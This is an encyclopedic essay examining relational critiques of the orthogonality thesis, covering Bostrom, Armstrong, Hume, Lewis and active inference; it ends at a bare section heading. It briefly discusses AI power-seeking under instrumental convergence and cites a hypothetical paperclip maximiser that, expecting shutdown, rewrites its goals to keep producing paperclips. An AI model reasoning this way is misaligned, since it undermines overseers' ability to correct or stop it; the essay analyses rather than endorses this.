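# Goals as relations between agent and environment: critiques of the orthogonality thesis

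## The orthogonality thesis and the relational view of goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent agent might pursue almost anything, including things that people find pointless. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a common premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some critics reject the idea, which the thesis seems to assume, that a goal is something inside the agent, like a setting on a dial. They argue that having a goal consists at least partly in the agent's relations to its environment, and that these relations also affect how intelligent the agent can be. If they are right, goals and intelligence cannot be combined as freely as Bostrom supposed.

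### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Animals and people are agents, and on most accounts some computer programs are too. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. For someone saving up for a boat, saving is an instrumental goal, and getting the boat is also instrumental if she only wants it to impress her brother.

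Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general," which can be called instrumental intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning skill matters most for predicting what a powerful system will do.

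To show how odd a final goal could be, Bostrom describes artificial agents whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi indefinitely, or to bring about as many paperclips as possible. He thinks skill at prediction and planning does not rule out such agents, because a search for good plans can serve any goal. He then states the thesis, calling intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes" because an agent's place on one does not fix its place on the other. In principle, he claims, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal". The thesis draws some support from the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs cannot move an agent to act without a distinct desire, though Bostrom denies that the thesis depends on that theory.

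Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they take up memory. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is integrated into how the agent makes decisions, which demands processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The second exception implies that merely storing a description of a goal in a system does not give the system that goal. Bostrom's integration requirement concerns relations among the agent's own parts, and the critics extend it to relations between the agent and the world.

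In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints "weak", but he dropped the adjective in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as the blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out. The post argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis, because they exclude indefinitely large regions of possible goals. It still accepts a looser version, that the goals of possible intelligences vary far more than experience with humans and animals would suggest.

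Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he concedes that, "taken literally," it "is false." Some goals are mathematically incompatible with changes in intelligence. His example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself (roughly, a true sentence that this version could not prove). Armstrong excludes all goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to consult. He makes claims only about which combinations of goals and intelligence can exist, not about how they change over time. He concentrates on high intelligence because anyone can make an agent stupider. Within those two limits, he claims that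 "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

This repair is reasonable when a goal explicitly mentions intelligence, because that gives a defender a clear and principled reason to exclude it. But if ordinary-looking goals also depended on intelligence in some less visible way, excluding them too would leave the thesis with no content. The relational critics claim to have found such a dependence.

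### Three readings of the thesis

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* illustrates this with two polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post acknowledges that the wording may have steered respondents, but the two interpretations differ greatly.

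On the possibility reading, for nearly every combination of a final goal and a level of intelligence, some possible agent has both. No survey of animals, people or existing AI systems could refute this, because the missing combinations might still be possible. A critic needs an argument that intelligent agents of any design cannot have some wide class of goals. A single impossible goal would not be enough, because the thesis is qualified by the words "more or less".

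According to Armstrong, such a critic must hold that there is a goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. A being with unlimited resources that had G would then fail if it tried to build an efficient algorithm with the same goal. So would a human society with a strong motive and a million years to do it. No reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evolutionary pressure could produce such an algorithm either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and for most goals that anyone can name he seems right. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds an argument from numbers. If a million bits specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. The article concedes that this argument is very generic. It also has little force against a critic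 who alleges a structural obstacle, because a property that no mind can have remains impossible however many possible minds there are.

The strong reading, from the same Arbital article, holds that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty for an intelligent agent beyond the goal's tractability, meaning how hard it is to work out which actions would achieve it. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but making paperclips is easy. If aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of wealth for each paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. According to the strong reading, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as those people, and it would need no blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

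The strong reading would be false if agents could stay committed to certain goals only by reasoning badly about themselves, or if they had special trouble designing successors that shared those goals. This would be so even if such agents were possible. In the Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a later version of the Arbital article, Yudkowsky attributes a worry of this sort to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano reportedly gives significant probability to the idea that only a subset of tractable goals can remain stable when powerful but bounded systems reflect on themselves. That subset might exclude the goals that are friendly to humans.

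The paperclip test shows only that paperclip-making is tractable as an instrumental goal. The people in the story want paperclips as a means to money, and their final goals are the ordinary human ones they would use the money for. Showing that an agent could have paperclips as its only final goal takes a further step, which a critic who thinks that final goals depend on needs or relationships will not accept. Armstrong tried to supply this step in the forum post *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier version of his paper. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and Armstrong suggests treating that person and the gunman as two parts of one algorithm, so that the combined system has the task as its goal. But he has to assume that the threatened part already values self-preservation, or some other small goal that the gunman controls, above everything else, so the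 construction extends the range of goals by starting from an agent that already has one.

The likelihood reading is the claim that real training and selection would produce intelligent agents with more or less any goal. This is an empirical claim. If capable systems from many different training processes ended up with similar goals, that would be evidence against the likelihood reading but not against the possibility reading. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise argues that showing a combination is possible has almost no bearing on how probable it is. Bostrom says that his paper does not show it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal. He also remarks that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values, which implies that some goals are more likely than others.

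Some of the evidence that critics offer against orthogonality belongs only under this reading. One commenter on the post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* describes training agents to play Minecraft. Rewarding an agent only for beating the game fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources works much better, although its goals then differ from the designer's. An agent's competence does depend here on what it is trained to value, but this holds relative to a training method, and the Arbital article explicitly allows that some architectures suit some goals badly. Another forum post, *Orthogonality is expensive*, treats full orthogonality as the inefficient end of a trade-off between general and specialised systems. That inefficiency affects a single system that has to serve every goal equally well, whereas a different agent for each goal would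 satisfy the strong reading.

### What depends on it

The thesis matters for AI risk mainly because it implies that developers cannot rely on greater intelligence to give a system good values. Arbital's article derives from orthogonality that people can build a nice AI, but that if they try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. Armstrong likewise says that for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning.

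Stronger conclusions need a second premise, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones, including staying in existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains how this fits together with the orthogonality thesis. Training a very capable agent does not guarantee that it cares about human welfare or dislikes power, and if most final goals favour seeking power, nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that the agent will not seek it. The possibility reading partly supports this modest conclusion, but the claim that catastrophe is probable needs the likelihood reading or something close to it.

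In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument for existential risk fails at a different point. It combines orthogonality with the claim that humans would lose control of a superintelligent AI. In their view, the two premises cannot be combined, because the claim about control requires general intelligence, while orthogonality holds only of instrumental intelligence. They still expect that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

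Refuting the orthogonality thesis would not by itself be reassuring. A proof that every intelligent agent must eventually pursue its own survival would refute the thesis and give people more reason to worry. Some critics recognize this. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a self-improving intelligence would not stay bound to a thin goal left over from training, but it grants that weird minds are possible and does not claim that smart systems turn out safe.

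### Goals as relations

In the usual picture of an agent, drawn from decision theory, one part represents how the world is and another ranks the ways it could be. Replacing the ranking doesn't change what the agent knows. On this picture the orthogonality thesis is close to obvious, and its defenders mainly have to show that real agents could resemble the picture.

On the relational view, an agent's goals consist, at least partly, in relations between the agent and its environment. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) identifies the assumptions that the usual picture needs, beginning with the assumption that the agent is clearly distinct from an environment given in advance. The paper notes that some states of the environment are more favourable than others relative to the agent's goals, but that the environment does not itself give out rewards. A more developed version of the relational view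 comes from enactivism, a school that explains mind through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as "transient attractors in a dynamic sensorimotor field". An attractor is a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into. The field here covers how an agent's movements and what it senses affect each other, so a goal in this sense belongs to the interaction between body and world.

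Definitions given by the thesis's defenders are sometimes relational too. Armstrong says, informally, that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The outcomes an agent reaches depend on its surroundings as well as its design, so an observer using this definition infers the goal from both together. Armstrong could answer that the ice cream is only evidence for a goal that lies wholly inside the agent, but his definition does not settle whether the goal lies there.

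Whether the critique succeeds depends on what kind of dependence the critics have in mind. A goal depends causally on a relation if the relation merely produced it, and constitutively if having the goal partly consists in standing in that relation. A scar depends causally on a wound and remains long after the wound has closed. Being a widow is constitutively relational, since a woman is a widow because her spouse has died, and no examination of her body could establish that. A rough test is to imagine changing the relation while keeping the inside of the agent exactly the same, and ask whether the agent still has the goal.

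A defender of orthogonality can accept that goals depend causally on the environment to any degree. Parents, schools and advertisements shape what people want, and nobody takes this to show that goals and intelligence cannot vary independently. Even striking cases may be only causal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to switch it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them, so it rewrites its own goals to give their desires equal weight with paperclips, because it expects more paperclips that way. Other agents have changed what it finally wants, and how far it changes depends on how intelligent it is. But the new goal is as internal as the old one was, so the example counts against the idea that goals stay fixed as intelligence grows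 without supporting the idea that a goal consists in a relation.

### The critics' argument

The relational critics come from several traditions and rarely set out their reasoning in the same form. Most of it fits one pattern:

1. Relations between an agent and its environment constitute the agent's final goals.
2. Those same relations fix or limit the agent's intelligence.
3. Therefore goals and intelligence cannot combine freely.

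Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes claims of both kinds. He argues that values originate in autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces its own parts, since whatever helps that process is good for the organism and whatever threatens it is bad. He also argues that an intelligence cut off from values could not tell what is relevant and would be overwhelmed by possibilities. Between these claims he places a third, causal one, that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. This may explain why the two go together in animals, but it does not show that they must do so in everything. His account of large language models also counts somewhat against (2). He regards them as remarkably intelligent and says that they have no stake in their own survival, so self-maintenance cannot be the relation that every intelligent system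 needs. He would reply that they have absorbed human values from text, and that these values also pick out what is relevant. But then the relation that limits intelligence is no longer the one that constituted an organism's goals, and the argument requires them to be the same.

Claim (3) does not follow from (1) alone. Even if a goal is a relation to the world, we cannot conclude from this that it is not a free setting and that the thesis is therefore false. Knowing that a property is relational does not, by itself, tell us which other properties it can go with. Being someone's neighbour, for example, is a relation. Nobody can be a neighbour alone, and a man stops being one when the family next door moves away, even if nothing about him has changed, but a neighbour can still be any height.

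A defender of orthogonality could therefore fully accept (1). To get an agent with a different goal, they would vary the relations and keep the intelligence fixed. Miller and colleagues distinguish weak from strong orthogonality. Their weak version holds that for almost any pairing of goal and intelligence, the two are compatible in some environment. Their strong version requires compatibility in every environment, so it differs from the strong reading on Arbital. If goals are relational, their weak version may still be true, because the environment can also be varied.

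Premise (2) has to rule this out, and the neighbour example suggests how it might. Whether someone is Anna's neighbour cannot vary independently of how far they live from her, because the locations of the two houses determine both. The critics need intelligence to be more like distance from Anna than like height. They also need the connection between intelligence and goals to be tight, since a thesis about "more or less any" goal would survive a slight constraint. How much they can conclude depends on how widely (2) holds. If it holds for every possible agent, it threatens the possibility reading. If agents can avoid it only by being less efficient, it threatens the strong reading. If it holds only for the agents that evolution and training tend to produce, it threatens only the likelihood reading. The later sections test both premises, starting with the Humean view of desire, which leads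 many philosophers to doubt (1).

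## Hume on belief, desire and value

Many philosophers who doubt that a goal could consist in a relation draw on David Hume's account of desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes a passion, his word for any emotion or desire, as an "original existence" that is not a copy of anything else. He writes that his anger no more refers to another object than his being sick or "more than five foot high" does. If desires are like this, nothing outside the agent can be part of what a desire is.

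Modern Humeans seldom go so far. People get angry at someone, and they want rain or a boat, so desires plainly have objects. Humeans usually keep the weaker idea that a desire does not represent how things are, so no discovery can show it to be false. This leaves open what makes a desire a desire for rain in particular, and the answer might well mention the agent's surroundings. Hume therefore gives less reason to reject premise (1) than he first seems to. He matters more to the question of whether intelligence constrains goals, where people often confuse three different claims.

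### The is-ought gap, inert reason and the fact-value dichotomy

The is-ought gap concerns inference. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complains that moral writers move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, introduces this as the claim that you can't deduce an "ought" from an "is".

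If that is correct, an agent that knew every fact of physics and psychology but reasoned only by deduction would never reach a moral conclusion. But intelligent agents do not reason only by deduction. Physicists have good grounds for believing in electrons, even though nobody can deduce from meter readings that electrons exist. An agent might also have moral premises from the start. And if it did conclude that it ought to stop making paperclips, it would change its behaviour only if such a conclusion could motivate it. The gap therefore gives orthogonality little support without a further claim about motivation.

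Hume's claim that reason is inert is about motivation. He divides reasoning into two kinds, demonstration, as in arithmetic, and reasoning from experience about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Similarly, Hume points out that we would never care that one thing causes another if we were indifferent to both. We find the connection by reasoning, but the impulse to act comes from a passion. He infers that reason cannot hold a passion back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. This is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions".

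Hume allows that we can loosely call a desire unreasonable in two cases. The desire may rest on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit he wrongly thinks is delicious and stops wanting it once he learns the truth. Or the person may choose means that will not achieve what he desires. A desire with neither fault cannot be called unreasonable, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger.

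Of Hume's claims, this one gives orthogonality the most support. Hume's "reason" is close to Bostrom's instrumental intelligence, since both mainly involve working out what leads to what. Armstrong describes the orthogonality thesis as analogous to Hume's view but narrower, because "intelligence" and "final goals" carry less moral weight than "reason" and "morality". If reason in this sense can neither create nor remove a final goal, making an agent more intelligent does not by itself push it towards any particular goal.

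Even when one thing does not influence another, some combinations of the two may be impossible. A brother's surname has no influence on his sister's, yet the two usually match because both come from the same parents. The relational critics similarly trace goals and intelligence to the same relations between agent and environment, so Hume's argument about the merchant does not bear on theirs.

The fact-value dichotomy came later, with the logical positivists of the twentieth century. They held that factual statements are true or false, whereas value judgements only express feelings or commands. They could point to a passage in which Hume says that a reader who looks for the vice in a wilful murder will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, until he turns to his own feeling of disapproval. But Hume was not a positivist. He calls the disapproval a matter of fact too, one that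 we feel rather than infer. The dichotomy would remove one threat to the orthogonality thesis, because if there are no facts about value, a brilliant agent cannot discover them and reform.

Hume argues that even if there are eternal standards of right, the same for every rational being, "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." This argument comes closer to Bostrom's thesis than anything else in the *Treatise*. Hume's opponents would have to show that the standards necessarily influence every well-disposed mind, however immense the differences between those minds. He thinks they cannot show this, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

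This reply has two limits. First, experience might show that all minds above a certain level of intelligence come to care about the same things. Such a law of nature would make the missing combinations impossible to build, though still conceivable. Second, the principle behind the reply, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe it in *Desire Beyond Belief*, rejects necessary connections only between *distinct* existences. Being a widow necessarily involves having had a spouse, but this is no counterexample to Hume's principle, because the two are not distinct. A relational critic who thinks that one relation is part of both an agent's goal and its intelligence denies that they are fully distinct, and Hume's principle cannot settle whether she is right.

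### What the Humean theory of motivation says

The modern version of the inertness claim is the Humean theory of motivation, which Michael Smith influentially defended in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He relies on the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers often explain with an example adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a trolley from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the detective's list does not match the trolley, he has made a mistake and should correct the list, whereas if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper should change what is in the trolley. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

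Smith explains this metaphor by what the two states do. When someone perceives that it is not raining, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear, but a desire for rain tends to persist and disposes her to bring rain about if she can. In his argument for the Humean theory, someone who acts for a reason has a goal, having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and such a state is a desire. Acting for a reason also requires a belief about means, but that belief is not enough without the desire.

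Opponents answer that one state might have both directions of fit. A kind person's conviction that her friend needs help could be both a belief about the friend and a disposition to help. Humeans reply that someone in a deep depression may still believe that she should help after losing all inclination to do so. This is good evidence that the belief and the desire are separate in people, but it is less clear that they must be separate in every possible mind, since a mind might be designed so that the conviction always motivates it to help.

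The Humean theory is also weaker than its use in this debate suggests. It requires a desire for every action, but it does not imply that any desire can accompany any set of beliefs. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) quotes a 1994 passage in which Smith says that Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that fully rational people would converge in what they want. Smith is a leading defender of the Humean theory, yet this view would count against orthogonality if "intelligence" meant full rationality.

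Bostrom avoids this problem because by "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction and planning. But then his argument rests mostly on that narrow definition, and the Humean theory adds little. Some Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, deny that desire alone can explain even the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Smith's definition of desire is also compatible with (1). He defines a desire by how it behaves, and a state that consisted partly in an agent's relation to its surroundings could behave in the same way.

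### Bostrom's three fallbacks

Bostrom expected some readers to reject the Humean theory, and he offers three ways orthogonality could survive without it. These face different difficulties.

Even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, the orthogonality thesis might survive, because an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs make it want. If believing that cruelty is wrong produces some wish to avoid cruelty, an agent with a much stronger desire for paperclips will still make paperclips. This reply works if beliefs only add to the motives an agent already has. The agent would then have a mixture of final goals, and kindness would decide between equally productive factories, but the desire for paperclips could outweigh it by any amount. The reply fails if the belief destroys the older desire, as learning that a fruit doesn't taste good ends the longing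 for it in Hume's example. Hume thought this happens only to desires that rest on a mistake. Someone who believes that wanting only paperclips also rests on a mistake, about what is worth wanting, will not accept that the desire would survive just because it is strong. The reply also assumes something the relational critics dispute, that an agent of any intelligence could simply happen to have the overriding desire.

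Another possibility is that motivating beliefs exist but a highly intelligent agent need not have them. Bostrom extends this to objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them. An agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still plan very well. The obvious worry is that such an agent would be bad at predicting people, because their behaviour depends so much on their morals. This would matter even if its goal were to count the sand on Boracay, since that would probably involve some dealings with the island's residents.

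This worry often has an easy answer. An anthropologist can learn exactly who will take offence at a broken taboo without thinking the taboo binding, and an artificial agent could treat human morality in the same way. But the worry remains if people sometimes act as they do because they have grasped a real moral fact, since predicting them in a new situation might then require grasping it too. A defender of the thesis could reply that an approximate model of their reactions would be enough. If the approximation is worse than real understanding, though, the agent has a blind spot that puts it at a disadvantage. Bostrom can accept this, since he allows that a superintelligent agent may lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. Such a blind spot would be consistent with the possibility reading of the thesis but not with the strong reading, which denies that the agent needs one.

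Finally, Bostrom suggests that some powerful optimising system might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires. Theories about how human beliefs produce motives would not apply to it. He says orthogonality would still hold if people could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. That condition is almost the thesis itself, so the suggestion shows that the thesis does not need the Humean theory, but gives no separate reason to think the thesis is true.

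The appeal to alien minds also raises the question of what makes it correct to say that a system without desires has a final goal. On Smith's account, a desire is any state that disposes a system to make the world fit that state, so a system that reliably turned matter into paperclips would seem to have a desire after all. The obvious alternative is to attribute goals by outcomes, as Armstrong does in his informal definition, though he concedes that deciding what counts as a goal-based agent is "very tricky". That definition is partly relational, so a defender who falls back on alien minds moves some way towards the relational view of goals, though not towards the claim that goals restrict intelligence.

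### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In "Desire as Belief" (1988), David Lewis tried to refute one kind of anti-Humeanism with mathematics. He imagined a member of a hiring committee who would love to have Neiss as a colleague but votes for Meane, because she believes that appointing Meane would be good. She seems to act on her belief and against her desires. Humeans reply that some desires are warm and others cold, and that a cold desire to hire the best candidate moved her. An anti-Humean could say instead that this cold desire is just her belief about what is good.

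Lewis makes the anti-Humean's proposal exact. Write C(A) for the probability that a rational agent gives to a proposition A, and V(A) for how desirable she finds it on a scale from 0 to 1. Write A° for the proposition that A is good. Ignoring degrees of goodness, the proposal is

V(A) = C(A°).

If an agent desires A exactly as much as she thinks it probable that A is good, then V(A), how much she desires A, equals C(A°), her probability that A is good. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) clearly explains the simpler form of the argument against this equation, which Lewis published in 1996. The argument also assumes Invariance, which is that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. If the equation still holds after she learns that A is true, V(A) must also equal C(A°|A), the probability that A is good given that A is true. So C(A°) and C(A°|A) must be equal,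 and must stay equal whatever she learns.

They do not. Suppose that A is rain tomorrow, and that a farmer thinks the four combinations of whether it will rain and whether rain would be good are equally likely. A reliable friend then tells her that it will rain, or that rain would be good, or both. She updates in the standard Bayesian way, ruling out the case where neither is true and keeping the relative probabilities of the other three.

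| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and rain would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rain, and rain would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No rain, but rain would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No rain, and rain would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first the probability that rain would be good is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given that it rains. After her friend's remark, the probability rises to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But given that it rains, it is still 1/2, because rain is good in one of the two equally likely rainy possibilities. By the equation, she should now desire rain to degree 2/3, but only to degree 1/2 once she learns that it will rain, which violates Invariance. At least one of these assumptions must be rejected, and Lewis thinks it should be the equation rather than Bayesian updating.

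Several replies attack steps in Lewis's argument. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects Invariance. In the decision theory that Lewis uses, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Once the farmer is certain of rain, being told about it is no longer news, so its desirability should change. Campbell accepts Invariance for the sake of argument and objects to the table. He argues that if the equation is true, the probability that A is good must already be the conditional probability of a good outcome given A. In that case, one cannot treat "rain" and "rain would be good" as independent propositions and spread probability over the four combinations. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests either adopting a version of causal decision theory or holding that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents.

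Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but reinterpret the equation. Lewis fixes the proposition A° before considering any particular agent, whereas they let it depend on the agent's state of mind. On a simple subjectivist theory, for example, "rain is good" means "I approve of rain", so it expresses different propositions for different speakers. When her friend's remark changes the farmer's state of mind, it may also change which proposition counts as "rain is good", so the 2/3 in the table may belong to a proposition that no longer matters.

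Lewis had anticipated this and thought the victory "too easy", because someone free to choose any proposition can nearly always find one with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that familiar ethical theories constrain the choice. Their answer faces a well-known problem for subjectivism, which is that two people who argue about whether rain is good seem only to be reporting their own attitudes. They think the problem is not decisive if the two people assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has gone wrong.

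Even if Lewis's proof is sound, it does not rule out the anti-Humean view that threatens orthogonality, which is that all rational agents want the same ultimate good. Let G be the proposition that this good comes about. The view is then V(A) = C(G|A), meaning that everyone values a thing according to how probable it makes G. If G replaces "rain would be good" in the farmer's table, the probability of G given rain is 1/2 before her friend speaks, 1/2 afterwards and still 1/2 once she knows that it will rain, so the view passes the test. As Campbell notes, Lewis called the view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and did not try to refute it, perhaps because he thought it had no real chance of being true.

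Most of the rescued versions of the original equation are compatible with orthogonality. Campbell's version allows equally well-informed rational agents to differ in what they ultimately value. If "good" means "what I approve of", a paperclip maximiser can believe that paperclips are good and so want them. One exception is a version that Hájek and Pettit discuss in connection with consequentialism, in which goodness is the same for everyone and only the agents' expectations differ. Agents that became better at prediction would then tend to converge on similar desires. Lewis's proof does not apply to that version either.

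Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives a further reason to doubt that decision theory can settle the dispute between Humeans and anti-Humeans about where goodness comes from. He argues that a rational person should desire things according to their expected goodness, so that a small chance of something wonderful can count for as much as the certainty of something fairly good. This principle is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks both sides should accept it.

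### Putnam and the pragmatists

Hilary Putnam argued against a strict separation of facts and values, most fully in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He rejected the claim that every statement can be sorted into a factual part and an evaluative part, but he accepted distinguishing the two for particular purposes.

Putnam's best-known evidence against the fact/value dichotomy is thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. One of his examples is "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, and a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions is explaining events. Defenders of the dichotomy try to split the word into a neutral description, such as "causing great suffering", and a separate condemnation. Putnam replies that the neutral description does not pick out the right cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but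 were not usually cruel, while someone can cruelly ruin a young person's talent without hurting them in any obvious way. He thinks one has to be able to take up the evaluative point of view to know which cases count.

A Humean can grant nearly all of this. Perhaps nobody could use "cruel" accurately without some grasp of why people mind cruelty, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses the word accurately will mind cruelty. A torturer may be very good at recognizing what is cruel and use that knowledge to choose his methods. Putnam has a good case that facts and values are entangled in language, but orthogonality concerns what an agent will pursue. To challenge it, he would also have to show that nobody can take up an evaluative point of view in imagination without coming to share it.

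Putnam's argument from epistemic values, the values that guide inquiry, is more fundamental because it concerns intelligence itself. Scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and plausible. Putnam recalls that physicists accepted Einstein's theory of gravitation over Alfred North Whitehead's rival theory about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that would decide between them. If such judgements are value judgements, no agent can find out how the world works without some values.

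Humeans usually answer that simplicity is valuable as a means, because simple theories tend to predict well. Putnam could fairly ask how anyone knows that, since the evidence for it will already depend on preferring some theories to others. It seems better to concede that intelligence has standards of its own, and perhaps also that what an agent wants affects how it divides the world into states. Intelligence is then not wholly value-free, but a standard for choosing theories is not a final goal. An agent could care about simplicity in its physics and use the physics to make paperclips, so a thesis about "more or less any" goal is compatible with these values.

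Pragmatists in the tradition of Charles Peirce and John Dewey trace the dichotomy back to Hume's account of experience. In the murder passage, the observer passively receives perceptions and finds no vice among them. Hume compares vice to colours and sounds, which he places in the mind rather than in objects. Pragmatists object that perceiving is something animals do as part of getting around and meeting their needs. A predator that follows a trail of footprints perceives them as leading to food. The food will satisfy its hunger, which is a fact about the animal and its surroundings and, on this view, also a value. Colour, too, depends on the light, the surface and the eye together, so "in the mind" and "in the object" are not the only options.

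The criticism of Hume's psychology is fair, and it makes (1) more attractive by giving value a third possible location. It gives much less support to (2). The predator and its prey are involved in the same event and could agree on every fact about it, yet one wants the chase to succeed and the other wants it to fail. Both are also capable, the predator at hunting and the prey at escaping. A Humean will add that the footprints matter to the predator only because it is hungry. Hume made the same point about causes and effects to which we are indifferent, and his argument there does not require perception to be passive. The pragmatists can still ask where the hunger itself comes from. If only a living body can have needs, and needs are the source of all goals, then Hume's account starts too late because it leaves out the origin of desires.

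### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, seems to abolish the Humean division between belief and desire. On this theory, an agent has a model that predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the agent can revise the model or act to make the prediction come true. Its preferences are also expectations, expressed as a prior, which is a probability distribution the agent has before it receives evidence. For example, a person's body "expects" a temperature of about 37°C, and she shivers or looks for a coat when she senses a lower one. She acts to fulfil the prediction, and seems to need no separate desire for warmth.

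In one common version the agent scores each plan by adding two quantities: how much it expects to learn, and how probable the plan's outcomes are under the preferred distribution (strictly, the average logarithm of that probability). The second quantity does the job that utility, a numerical measure of how much an agent wants each outcome, does in ordinary decision theory. The translation also runs the other way. Take any utility function U over a finite set of outcomes and give each outcome o the prior probability

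P(o) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. If a paperclip has utility 2 and no paperclip has utility 0, the agent will "expect" a paperclip with probability of about 0.88. It will then choose plans that make paperclips likely, apart from any it prefers for what they would teach it. An agent that expects sand counts to be completed works in the same way.

So if designers can choose the priors freely, the independence returns. Similarly, Armstrong calls orthogonality "trivially true" for agents with an explicit utility function, because a designer could substitute one function for another. Many active inference programs are just as easy to alter. They store preferences in one array and beliefs about how the world changes and produces observations in others, so a programmer can replace the preferences without changing the beliefs.

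Smith's test for telling desires from beliefs also still works. An ordinary belief about the temperature changes when a thermometer reading contradicts it. The expectation of a 37°C body temperature persists through a cold night and leads the agent to find a blanket. The theory describes desires in terms of probability, but it still distinguishes expectations that yield to the evidence from expectations that make the agent change the evidence.

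Two complications remain. In some models of movement, the equations that predict what an arm will feel include expectations about where it will go, so changing the goal also changes the predictions. That makes the goal harder to replace in an existing agent, but another agent could have different equations, which is all the possibility reading requires. Very strong preferences can also outweigh the value of learning, since both contribute to one score. An agent with an extremely sharp prior may explore too little and end up knowing less. This links goals to intelligence, but the link depends on how sharp a preference is, and it applies equally to preferences for paperclips and for human welfare. A designer can weaken it by rescaling the preferences or by having the agent plan far enough ahead to see what it would gain by exploring.

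Supporters of active inference will object that real agents cannot have just any priors. An animal that expected a body temperature of 50°C would soon die, so the animals that exist have priors that suit their survival. This explains causally why certain preferences are common, which bears on the likelihood reading. But a program on a computer maintained by other people can expect almost anything without coming to harm. To threaten the possibility reading, supporters would have to show that an expectation counts as a preference only when the agent's survival depends on it.

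## Purpose as feedback in cybernetics

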